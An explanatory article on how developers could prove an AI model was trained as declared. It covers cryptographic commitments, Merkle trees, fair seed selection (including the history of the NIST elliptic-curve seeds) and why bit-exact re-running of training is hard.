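# Proving that an AI model was trained as declared: commitments, repeatable training and cryptographic proofs

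## What has to be proved about a training run, and to whom

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. A large model has billions of weights, which a program sets in a process called training. The program runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The file contains the weights as they are when training ends.

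Developers say that a model learned only from licensed text, that they trained it from scratch, or that it reflects the preferences of a broad public. Outsiders have mostly had to take these claims on trust. Verifiable training is a branch of cryptography and machine learning that tries to replace some of this trust with checks. These range from repeating the whole run to verifying a mathematical proof, which takes far less computation than the training did.

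### Training as a function

Training is a computation, so one can write it as a function:

final weights = Train(code, data, settings, starting weights, seed)

The code contains the rule for shifting the weights, and the settings include how large each shift may be. The starting weights are either random numbers or the weights of an earlier model. The seed is the number from which the program generates all its "random" choices, such as the order of the data. These four inputs and the training data, as the developer states them, make up the declared procedure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, describes the general worry about any program as doubt that "Output = Program (Input)". Training is a case with an unusually large input and a very long program.

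Inside the function is a chain of training steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write each step as

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights before step i and dᵢ for the batch of data that the step uses. The remaining term, sᵢ, is the optimizer state, a running memory of recent shifts that many update rules keep. Each step starts from exactly what the previous one left. One false link therefore spoils the claim about the final weights, but anyone who holds the inputs and the output of a single step can check that step alone.

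Suppose a developer collects one rating of a model's answers from each of 10,000 people, and says that it trained the model on these ratings, using each one once. In batches of 100 ratings, that takes 100 steps. The developer releases the model and publishes a hash of the code and data. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can compute quickly, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. If someone later changes a single rating, the hash will be completely different.

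The finished weights would not be enough to establish whether the developer told the truth about the training. For example, a very simple model could have a single weight, equal to the share of raters who approved of an answer. If 6,200 of 10,000 raters approved, the weight is 0.62. It is also 0.62 if the developer discarded half the ratings and 3,100 of the remaining 5,000 raters approved. Real training is far more complicated than taking an average, but it can also reach the same result in many ways. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a dishonest developer can simply declare that the finished weights were the starting weights, which leaves no training to explain.

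A Korean dispute in January 2026 shows how little a comparison of weights can settle. The startup Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government project to build national AI models. Ko Suk-hyun, head of another startup, accused Upstage of adapting a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, he had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep the values inside a model on a steady scale, and found a cosine similarity (a measure of whether two lists of numbers point the same way) of 96.8%. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that independently trained models naturally resemble each other in this part. He also said, as Digital Today reported, that the part makes up about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% is completely different. His first point is a real objection to Ko's method, but the small size of the part Ko compared is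 not evidence that the rest is different. Kim also presented evidence from outside the finished model, showing training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run) to about 70 officials and industry people.

### Four claims inside one sentence

"We trained this model on these 10,000 ratings" sounds like one claim. It contains four, and a developer could be honest about some and lie about the others:

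- The developer fixed the code, data, settings, starting weights and seed before training.
- The developer's computers carried out the declared steps on those inputs.
- Nothing else went into the weights.
- The model that people now use is the one that came out.

Fixing the inputs beforehand matters because a developer could otherwise train twenty models, with different seeds or different subsets of raters, and declare only the run whose result it liked. Everything it later said about that run would be true. To address this, the developer can make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a value that fixes the inputs without revealing them, and open it later. The published hash in the example is a simple commitment, and it helps only if it was published before training began.

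A hash does not show that anyone ran the code on the data. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that even if an auditor establishes that a dataset contains nothing harmful or copyrighted, the developer may have trained on a different one. Most of the technical work goes into proving that the declared run took place. A verifier can repeat the run, or spot-check a log of checkpoints and batches (proof-of-learning). The developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the steps are correct, which reveals nothing else. A sealed part of the chip can also sign a statement of which program it ran.

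It is harder to prove that nothing else was used, since that is a claim about an absence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, describes an obvious trick in which a developer trains on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. Every step on the trust's data is then genuine, and the extra data enters the chain through the starting weights. A verifier could rule out additions by checking every step from starting weights it knows to be clean, but not by checking only some steps or accepting the starting weights on trust. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that takes much less computation than the training will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, so they aim to catch developers who falsify a substantial fraction of the data. Fifty invented ratings among 10,000 would be half a percent.

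Both halves of this difficulty have come up in practice. In the Korean project, the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud in January 2026 over the starting point. Naver had used openly licensed video and audio components from elsewhere, and The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) gives the ministry's reason as the failure to train with newly initialized weights. The dispute over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about undeclared data. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training on Fable's outputs. The dispute continued even though K3 is an open-weight model, as NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* notes. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s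 Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts objected that the officials had given no evidence, and that a Moonshot employee said Fable became public only two weeks before K3 did. The short interval makes heavy use of the public version of Fable implausible, but it doesn't exclude some use in a late finishing stage, or the use of earlier American models. By October, DeepSeek and Moonshot faced similar accusations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). A developer accused of using undeclared data has no established way to prove that it didn't.

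Liu and Sharma designed their system to let a verifier ask whether the developer used a given piece of data or left it out. When both the data and the weights are open, the system protects against undeclared additions and false claims of omission. When only the weights are open, it protects only against undeclared additions.

The last thing to prove is that the model in use is the declared one. If people can download the weights, they can compute a hash and compare it with the published one. Most people reach a model through a company's servers and see only its answers. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) observe in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that these customers cannot tell whether the company has swapped in a cheaper model. Reuel and colleagues list as an open question how to verify that the deployed version is the audited one. The tools for this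 are a commitment to the weights and either sealed hardware or a proof that a given answer came from the committed model. The same link between the committed and deployed models matters for proofs that ignore the training history and establish facts about the finished weights, such as a score on a fixed test. Balan and colleagues knew of no work, as of 2025, that connected all the stages from raw data to a user's answer.

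### Prover, verifier and two kinds of error

The prover makes a claim about a training run, and the verifier checks it. Cryptographers call a checking method complete if the verifier always accepts honest claims, and sound if the verifier accepts false claims only with a small, stated probability. A method needs both properties to be useful, because a verifier could achieve completeness by accepting every claim, or soundness by rejecting every claim.

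In the ratings example, suppose the developer faked 10 of the 100 steps and the verifier repeats 20 steps at random. The chance that the verifier misses all ten fakes is about 9.5%. If the developer faked only one step, the chance of missing it is 80%. Soundness is therefore always defined for a cheat of a given size, and Liu and Sharma's theorem bounds the chance of acceptance in terms of k, the number of invalid steps. They give a separate bound for the case in which every recorded step is valid but the weights the developer presents never occurred in the run, which is a way of lying about the model in use.

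Choi and colleagues require their verifier to accept an honest run with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and to reject a false account of the data with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because hardware noise can make two runs of the same procedure end with slightly different weights, and requiring an exact match would lead it to reject honest runs. Dishonest developers can exploit the same tolerance. Liu and Sharma, by contrast, prove that their verifier accepts every honest run with probability exactly 1.

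A useful method also has to cost the verifier much less than the training did. A verifier could repeat the whole run, but Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

### Who wants the proof

The people who want proof fear different things and are allowed to see different amounts, so what counts as a good proof depends on who wants it.

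Proof-of-learning began with ownership disputes, in which an owner who says that a rival stole its model must show that it did the training. The evidence is good enough for this purpose if faking it costs at least as much as training, because a thief then gains little. Choi and colleagues stress that a developer with something to hide from a regulator may spend far more than the original run cost to produce a convincing false history, so a log that would settle an ownership dispute may not satisfy a regulator. However, they also assume that the developer lies only if it expects to get away with it. A fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter a company that could lose its reputation and its licence.

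The Korean ministry is an early example of a government acting as verifier. It required that Solar Open 100B start from random weights and that its training be completely traceable. Ten outside specialists judged this by reading the competing teams' technical reports and training logs, with no stated probability of error. Upstage, the model's developer, passed that round and, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026), the next one in August.

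The European Union relies on disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Later that month the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that incorrect or misleading answers can bring fines. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the threat of a fine works only to the extent that someone can find out that a summary is false.

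Customers who pay another company to train a model want to know that the company used the data and settings they paid for. Balan and colleagues treat this as a central case. Rival states want assurance about each other's military systems but will not reveal their own secrets to get it. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme for such conditions, in which the verifier sees hashes of the weights and training data but never the weights or data themselves.

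The 10,000 raters and the public that the developer says its model will serve are in the weakest position because they cannot inspect confidential files, which a regulator might be able to do. They first want procedural regularity, meaning that the developer consistently applied the rule it announced, one rating per person. Allen and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which a community votes on how developers should train a model and a developer that cannot prove it complied forfeits a deposit. They add that verifiable training lags far behind what the most advanced models would need.

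Such a public needs a proof it can check without access to the files. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) gives a suitable definition. The training algorithm is public, and the prover runs it on a dataset D with training randomness J to get a model M. The prover then publishes a commitment to D, J and M, along with a proof that the algorithm produces M from D and J. The verifier receives the commitment and the proof and answers yes or no.

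## Commitments that fix the code, data and seed before training

The published hash in the ratings example fixes the code and data but does not always keep them secret. A full commitment scheme does both, like a sealed envelope that the developer leaves in public view.

### Committing and opening

A commitment scheme has two phases. In the commit phase the developer takes a message m, which can be a single number or an entire dataset, draws a random value r, and publishes

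c = Commit(m, r)

In the open phase, the developer reveals m and r. Anyone can then recompute Commit(m, r) and compare the result with c. The scheme must be hiding, so an outsider cannot learn anything about m from c before the opening. It must also be binding, so the developer cannot find a different message m′, with some r′, that gives the same c. Balan and colleagues describe a provider that opens the commitment only to a regulator, or that keeps it closed and refers to it in zero-knowledge proofs.

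No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If only one message fits c, someone with unlimited computing power can learn m by trying every message with every r until one pair produces c. If several messages fit c, a developer with unlimited computing power can find a second one. Every practical scheme therefore relies on some search taking too long to carry out.

The simplest scheme uses a hash function H such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes:

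c = H(r ‖ m)

The sign ‖ joins two pieces end to end. The value r, called the salt, is here 32 random bytes that the developer draws afresh for each commitment. To break the binding property, the developer would need to find two inputs with the same hash. It may choose both freely, which is easier than matching a given hash, but it would still have to compute about 2¹²⁸ hashes. At 10²¹ hashes a second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, that would take about ten billion years.

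Without the salt, the commitment hides m only if nobody can guess m. If a developer publishes the plain hash of one person's rating on a scale from 1 to 5, an outsider can find the rating by hashing all five values. A seed is often a 32-bit number, and one graphics card can hash all 4.3 billion or so possibilities within seconds. Even with a large dataset, anyone who holds a copy can hash it and see whether the result matches. With the salt, an outsider would also have to guess 32 random bytes. The salt should have a fixed length, because otherwise the developer could later move the boundary between salt and message, so that the salt "ab" with the message "cd" becomes the salt "a" with the message "bcd".

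### One short value for a billion documents

If a whole dataset has a single hash, the verifier needs all the documents to check that any one of them belongs to it. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, avoids this problem. The developer builds one for eight documents d₁ to d₈ as follows.

1. It draws a salt rᵢ for each document and computes a "leaf", hᵢ = H(0 ‖ rᵢ ‖ dᵢ).
2. It hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂), and does the same for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
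3. It hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. It hashes the last pair and publishes the result, the root.

To prove later that d₃ is in the set, the developer gives the verifier d₃, its salt and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The verifier computes h₃ from the document and the salt, then h₃₄, then h₁₂₃₄, and finally the root, which must match the published one. To make a document that isn't in the set pass this check, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path.

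Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. A set of 2³⁰ documents, a little over a billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. If the developer published a single hash of the full list of leaves, it would have to send the whole list, about 34 gigabytes. Building the tree takes little computation beyond reading and hashing every document once, because it adds only about a billion short hashes.

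The 0 and the 1 in the formulas distinguish hashes of documents from hashes of pairs. Without them, a developer could present h₃ as a salt and h₄ as a document, with a path one hash shorter, and the verifier's check would still pass. Each document has its own salt because the proof for d₃ gives the verifier the leaf h₄. If document 4 were an unsalted rating from 1 to 5, the verifier could find it by hashing all five possible ratings. The path also proves the document's position, since the verifier has to know at each level whether its own hash goes on the left or the right. In training, position determines which batch a document goes into.

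In the example of 10,000 ratings, the path has 14 hashes, which is 448 bytes. The developer could send each rater a receipt with her salt and path, and she could check on her own that the published root contains her rating. If the developer altered 500 ratings and 100 raters picked at random checked their receipts, the chance that none of them found an alteration would be about 0.6%. These checks can't detect ratings attributed to invented raters, because no real person holds a receipt for them.

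### Showing that a document is absent

A publisher may want proof that its book is not in the training set. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the developer would have to open every leaf to show this. A shorter proof is possible if the developer puts a plain hash of each document in its leaf and sorts the leaves by hash in increasing order. The publisher computes the hash x of its book, and the developer opens two neighbouring leaves, say 512 and 513, one with a hash below x and the other with a hash above it. If the tree is sorted, no leaf can contain x. For 2³⁰ documents, this proof takes at most 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes.

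The argument fails if the leaves are out of order, because the developer could have put the book at position nine million. So somebody has to check the order of the whole tree once, or the developer has to prove the order in zero knowledge. A sparse Merkle tree avoids this problem by giving every possible hash its own fixed place, so a verifier can check whether a document is in the right place by looking at that document alone. The tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, nearly all of them empty, and the proof that a document is absent is a path to its empty place. Most hashes on that path belong to empty branches whose values everyone knows in advance, so the proof is still about a kilobyte.

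A hash identifies only an exact file, which weakens both designs and would weaken any other arrangement of leaves. If the developer deleted one comma from the book, its hash would change, and the proof that x is absent would still be valid. Developers could reduce the problem by stripping punctuation and spacing before hashing, and by hashing short overlapping passages instead of whole books, but a paraphrase would still go undetected. The proof also reveals the plain hashes of the two neighbouring documents to the verifier, who can test guesses against them.

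### Polynomial commitments

Merkle trees are good for opening single items, but a proof about training has to cover billions of numbers at once, for example to show that one long list is the sum of two others. Many proof systems use polynomial commitments for this. To commit to a list of n numbers, the developer finds the one polynomial p of degree below n for which p(1) is the first number, p(2) the second, and so on. It publishes a short value that fixes p. Afterwards it can prove what p equals at any point z that the verifier names, without revealing the rest of p.

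Two different polynomials of degree below n agree at fewer than n points. The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, so if two lists of 2³⁰ numbers differ anywhere, the polynomials that encode them agree at a random point with a probability below 2⁻²²⁵. To check a sum of two lists, the verifier asks for the values of all three polynomials at one random point z and checks that the two lists' values add up to the value for the sum. The developer must publish its commitments before it learns z, because otherwise it could construct false lists that pass the check.

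In one widely used family of these schemes, the commitment and the proof take only 48 bytes each, but someone must first generate public numbers from a secret and then destroy the secret. Anyone who kept it could forge openings. Balan and colleagues explain that such systems need either a trusted third party or a joint computation by several parties to produce these numbers. Other schemes use only hashes and need no secret, but their proofs are longer.

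### What to commit to, and when

A developer who commits only to "the training data" leaves itself many other ways to steer the result.

| What the developer commits to | What it could still change without this |
|---|---|
| Code, with the versions of all software libraries | The rule for updating the weights |
| Raw data and the program that filters it | Which documents the filter throws out |
| Final training data, in order | Which items the model sees, how often and when |
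| Settings, including the number of steps | When to stop, and so which checkpoint to release |
| Starting weights, or the rule that generates them | Whether the model has already learned from other data |
| Rule that produces the seed | Every "random" choice in the run |

Balan and colleagues identify the filtering of raw data into the final training set as a stage that current systems do not make fully verifiable. If the developer commits to both datasets and to the filter program, an auditor can at least rerun the program later and check whether it produces the training set from the raw data.

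Some data, such as the ratings people often give to a partly trained model's answers, cannot exist when training begins. The developer therefore makes a separate commitment before each stage of training and includes in it the hash of the previous commitment. Nobody can later insert or reorder stages without changing all the hashes that follow.

A commitment needs to be recorded somewhere the developer doesn't control, because a developer can edit its own website, including the dates. A timestamping service can sign the commitment together with the time, but then verifiers have to trust the service. From 1995 the company Surety printed a weekly hash in *The New York Times*, so a forger would have had to alter the copies in every library. Public append-only logs make changes to old entries detectable with software. Web browsers rely on such logs for security certificates. Each log is a Merkle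 tree, and anyone who saved an old root can check that the new tree only adds entries to the old one. A developer can also put its hash into a Bitcoin transaction, which dates it to within a few hours.

All of these show that the commitment existed by a certain date, but not that training began after it. A developer could finish the model in March, commit to its procedure in April and announce the start of training in May.

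A developer could also commit to twenty training procedures, run them all, and open only the commitment for the model it prefers. Because commitments hide their contents, the other nineteen would reveal nothing about the procedures behind them. The defence is a register with one named entry per announced model, in which an unopened commitment counts against the developer.

### A seed that the developer chose

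The seed is a single number that the program uses to set the random starting weights, the order of the data and any random selection among the data. Committing to one number is easy, but choosing it fairly is much harder.

Publishing the seed is useful because it makes the run repeatable. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a study of how public bodies could prove that they apply their own rules, discusses a lottery whose code everyone can read but whose random number generator gives different numbers each time. Nobody can confirm that the announced winners came from that code. Besides repeatability, the paper requires random inputs to lie "beyond the control of any interested party", but a developer who picks its own seed controls all of them.

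For example, suppose 6,200 of 10,000 raters approved of an answer, and the developer declares that it will train on 1,000 of these ratings, selected at random using the seed. A typical seed gives an approval rate within about one and a half percentage points of 62%. A developer who tries 1,000 seeds can expect rates ranging from about 57% to 67%. It then commits to the seed it prefers, trains the model and reveals everything it committed to. Any auditor who repeats the run will get the same weights, because the developer used the declared seed, the declared rule and real ratings. But the developer was still able to choose the approval rate in its training data from a range of about ten percentage points.

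*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), a paper on the encryption standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the general rule. If a property turns up by chance with probability ε, someone who may choose among N independent candidates can get it with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

which is close to Nε when Nε is small. With 1,000 seeds, a result that one run in a thousand would produce becomes available with a probability of 63%. A one-in-a-hundred result is practically certain.

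To search 1,000 seeds for a favourable one, a developer would have to train a large model in full 1,000 times. The computation this takes protects the long early stage quite well, but it does little to protect the short finishing stages, in which developers train on ratings and set much of the model's manner and opinions. It gives no protection where the seed only selects a sample, because the developer can examine the sample without training.

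An innocent-looking seed does not help much either. Programmers often use 0, 1, 42, 1234, the current year or the digits of π, and a developer could defend any of a hundred such numbers as a natural choice. In the ratings example, the best of 100 seeds would still give about 66%.

### The seeds of the US elliptic-curve standards

The best-documented dispute about a seed comes from cryptography. Much of the internet's security uses elliptic curves, which in this setting are equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated modulo a large prime number. The choice of b determines the curve, and some curves are weak. In 2000 NIST published a set of curves in which b was derived from the hash of a seed. The standard included the seeds, which came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), but did not explain how the agency had made them.

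Several standards called such curves "verifiably random". The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein and six co-workers, under the name BADA55 Research Team, challenged this claim in *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014). On their web page they object that "what is being verified is merely a hash computation", so a curve passes the test whether its seed came from dice or from a long search. They produced about 250 curves that met all the usual security criteria and in which b began, in hexadecimal, with BADA55EC. The chance of a random b beginning this way is 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The search took around two days on 41 graphics processors. According to the team, someone who knew a secret attack on one curve in a trillion could use a larger but still feasible search to find a vulnerable curve with a valid seed, and then advertise it as random.

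In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda said he thought the NSA had not tried seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve. He relied on Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes's argument that this would have worked only if weak curves were so common that academic and industrial researchers were unlikely to have missed them for 25 years. He also thought weak seeds would have made a bad backdoor, since anyone who discovered the weakness could use it too. But he could not say where the seeds came from. According to a story in circulation, Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed an English sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise" with a counter, then lost the exact wording when his computer was replaced. Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of without success, and died in 2023. That year Valsorda offered $12,288 for the sentences,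 or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity, and called on password crackers to guess them.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the origin of the published seeds in less than half an hour, and that they had not come from a sentence. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model guessed that a 1990s program would have used a standard random number generator, and tested 34 combinations of such generators against the seeds. In several seeds the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, a mark of lrand48, a generator that comes with the C programming language. The odds of this by chance were one in 5,810. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran it backwards to the number that had started it. In ten cases that number was a clock time between May 1997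 and April 1998. According to Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA*, each reconstructed state reproduces all 160 bits of its seed, which rules out coincidence.

A clock and a standard generator are unsafe for making a secret key but nearly harmless for making a public seed, and they leave much less room for a rigged choice than people had feared. Before the discovery, the only known limit on how many seeds the NSA could have tried was its computing power. Now we know the starting time must be one of the seconds in a period of at most twelve months, which gives about 31 million possibilities. If each run offered three valid curves to choose from, N is a little under 100 million, and the chance of finding a curve with a one-in-a-trillion weakness is about one in 10,000.

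Some choice of seed remains. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997. Infobae reports that the 876th candidate also met all the requirements and that the program passed it over. Valsorda had estimated a 99% chance that the search would end before the 1,175th try, and a program that took the first valid candidate would have stopped at 876. Nobody has explained why it went on. According to Enter.co, Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. The arithmetic supports that, because passing over one or two valid candidates only multiplies N by two or three. The origin of one seed, for the curve B-163, is still unknown.

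If the NSA had published the generator and the starting times in 2000, anyone could have repeated the calculation in seconds, and only the skipped candidates would have needed explaining. An AI developer who publishes a bare seed leaves outsiders where cryptographers were for 26 years, able to check everything that follows from the number but not how the developer arrived at it.

### Taking the choice away

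One remedy is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at fixed times. NIST itself runs one that issues 512 bits every minute. Users have to trust NIST not to rig it, whereas in a network called drand several organisations produce each value jointly, so that no single member can predict or alter it. The developer would proceed like this:

1. It publishes a commitment c to everything except the seed, and names a future beacon value, such as the one for noon on 1 March.
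2. At noon on 1 March the beacon publishes its value v.
3. The developer computes the seed as H(v ‖ c) and starts training.

The developer must name in advance which beacon value it will use, because otherwise it could wait through a thousand values and choose the one it liked. The procedure also establishes the earliest time the run could have started, which timestamps alone do not. The starting weights and the data order depend on v, which nobody knew before noon on 1 March, so the declared run cannot have begun earlier.

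The source of randomness needs scrutiny. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* warns against "some half-baked idea" for generating elliptic curves from Bitcoin data, whose randomness might turn out to be open to manipulation. For example, a Bitcoin miner can discard a block if it dislikes the hash. The miner then loses the reward for that block, which is a strong deterrent unless a great deal depends on the seed.

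A beacon cannot prevent a developer from abandoning a finished model they dislike and registering a "new" project with a new seed, but each attempt leaves an entry in the public register. A private search over seeds would leave no such record.

The other remedy is to have several parties contribute to the seed. Each party, including the developer and perhaps a regulator and a group representing the raters, draws a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are published, the parties reveal their numbers, and the seed is the sum modulo 2²⁵⁶. The seed is random if at least one party drew its number at random and kept it secret until the others had committed. Without the commitments, the last party to announce its number could choose it to produce any seed it wanted.

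The last party to open still has a small advantage because it sees all the other openings first. It can compute the seed and refuse to open if it dislikes the result. If the rest then go ahead without it, the refuser has chosen between two seeds. A group of k parties acting together can choose among as many as 2ᵏ. Ten parties could have up to 1,024 seeds, which would again let a developer search privately for a seed it likes. To prevent this, the participants can require a deposit that a refuser forfeits, or they can split each number among themselves beforehand so that a majority can reconstruct a missing one. Choi and colleagues include a protocol for agreeing on the seed in their scheme for checking training logs, and Kroll and colleagues apply fair random choice to the US diversity visa lottery.

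### What a commitment cannot show

A Merkle root, like a plain hash, does not show that anyone trained on the data. If the developer never trained on the 10,000 ratings, every rater's receipt would still be valid, because nothing connects the root to the weights.

Undeclared data also undermines proofs of absence, which cover only the committed set. A developer can leave a book out of that set and still train the model on it separately.

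A root can also commit to fabricated data, because the hash of 10,000 invented ratings looks like any other hash. Digital signatures help if each rater signs her own rating and the leaf contains the signature, but someone must still vouch that the signing keys belong to real and different people. For photographs, Balan and colleagues describe a standard called C2PA, under which a camera signs each picture as it takes it. The camera's signature can't verify a cropped or resized version, and developers routinely resize pictures before training, so they need a separate proof that the training pictures came from the signed originals.

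Finally, a commitment does not show why the developer chose the data. The developer may have recruited 40,000 raters and committed to only the 10,000 whose views it liked. It could rule this out by committing to a recruitment rule before it recruited anyone, much as Kroll and colleagues ask public bodies to record a policy before they know whom it will affect. But the developer would still write the rule, so it could commit in a public log, months ahead, to recruiting only its own shareholders, and each of them would hold a valid receipt.

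## Re-running the training exactly and settling disagreements

The most direct way to connect the committed inputs to the finished weights is to publish the inputs so that others can repeat the whole declared procedure and compare hashes of the weights. If the developer in the ratings example had altered one rating or added an undeclared document, some weights would almost certainly differ in their last digits, which would change the hash. But the test works only if honest runs produce exactly the same weights, which ordinary training software does not guarantee.

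### What open projects release

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the community project Marin release their weights, training data and recipes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an outsider with enough computers could use such a release to build a similar model, but not the same one. Even if everyone were honest, the outsider's weights would differ slightly from the published ones, so comparing the two could not expose a developer who had added a few undeclared documents.

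Researchers often call such projects reproducible, but in a weaker sense than verification needs. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use the word when a different team obtains the original results with the original code and data, which a matching benchmark score would satisfy. Comparing hashes requires bit-exact determinism, meaning that re-running a computation gives the same result down to the last bit, and the auditor's hardware must give that result too. Some companies have achieved determinism internally. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system of its V4 model deterministic from end to end, but it has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the run.

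Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that outsiders could check every step. Gensyn published the whole pretraining dataset, the code, a hash for every training step, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, and a program that replays steps on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most AI training). Engineering problems interrupted it six times, and after each restart the team checked the hashes of the repeated steps against the original hashes. The paper does not report that anyone has repeated the whole run.

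Repeating it would take about 34,000 GPU-hours, or $85,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. A university could pay that. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 31 million GPU-hours according to Meta's model card, which would cost $77 million at the same price. Few organisations other than Meta's competitors could spend that much on a check. The finishing stages would cost far less to repeat. In the example, training on the 10,000 ratings takes 100 steps, and a raters' association could pay to repeat those if it had the weights from the start of that stage.

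Gensyn proposes to divide the compute-heavy part among volunteers. A volunteer's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the partial results in the same order as the original cluster, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. The original run took about 28 seconds a step, so replaying the hundred steps between two published checkpoints would take roughly a day and a half on one H100. The run has 810 such stretches. If 810 volunteers each picked one at random, about 37% would go unchecked, so the volunteers need a shared list. Someone also has to vouch for them, because a dishonest developer could invent auditors as easily as it could invent raters.

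An auditor who replays the whole run still cannot tell how the developer chose it. Open-1B's seed, for example, is 42, a number that its developers chose themselves. The Gensyn team also describes an earlier run that it had to correct because the updates to the weights slowly grew too large after about 116 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Such corrections are normal engineering, but an auditor cannot learn about earlier runs from the hashes of the final one. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit does not remove bias from a model, but it lets an auditor know exactly which data could have caused the bias.

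### Why two honest runs end differently

Computers store most of the numbers in training in floating-point form, the binary version of scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 10⁸ the numbers that this format can represent lie 8 apart, so the chip rounds every result in that region to a multiple of 8. The order of an addition can therefore change its result:

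(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

In the second line the chip first computes −99,999,999, rounds it to −10⁸, and loses the 1. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, and a training step computes billions of such sums. Each training step starts from the previous step's rounded results, so a difference in the last digit spreads.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, measured how fast this happens. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on an AMD chip and on an NVIDIA chip, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The training loss, which measures the model's error, already differed at the first step. On educational web text, the median gap was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%, although neither chip had malfunctioned.

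Some of the variation arises inside a single GPU. Language models use a component called attention to relate each word to other words, and during training a "backward pass" through it works out how each weight should change. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that hundreds of small processors on the GPU each calculate part of the same sum and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of these additions depends on timing, so the same GPU can give different answers on two runs.

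A different chip changes the results further, because it divides the work differently and its matrix circuits add numbers in an order that the manufacturer does not fully document. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computing 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 + (−65504) × 1 + 1 × 0.001 in 16-bit arithmetic. The exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020, and its L40S gives 0.

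Donaghy and colleagues list other mismatches. Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also generate different sequences of pseudorandom numbers from the same seed, so a declared procedure that specifies a seed must also specify the generator.

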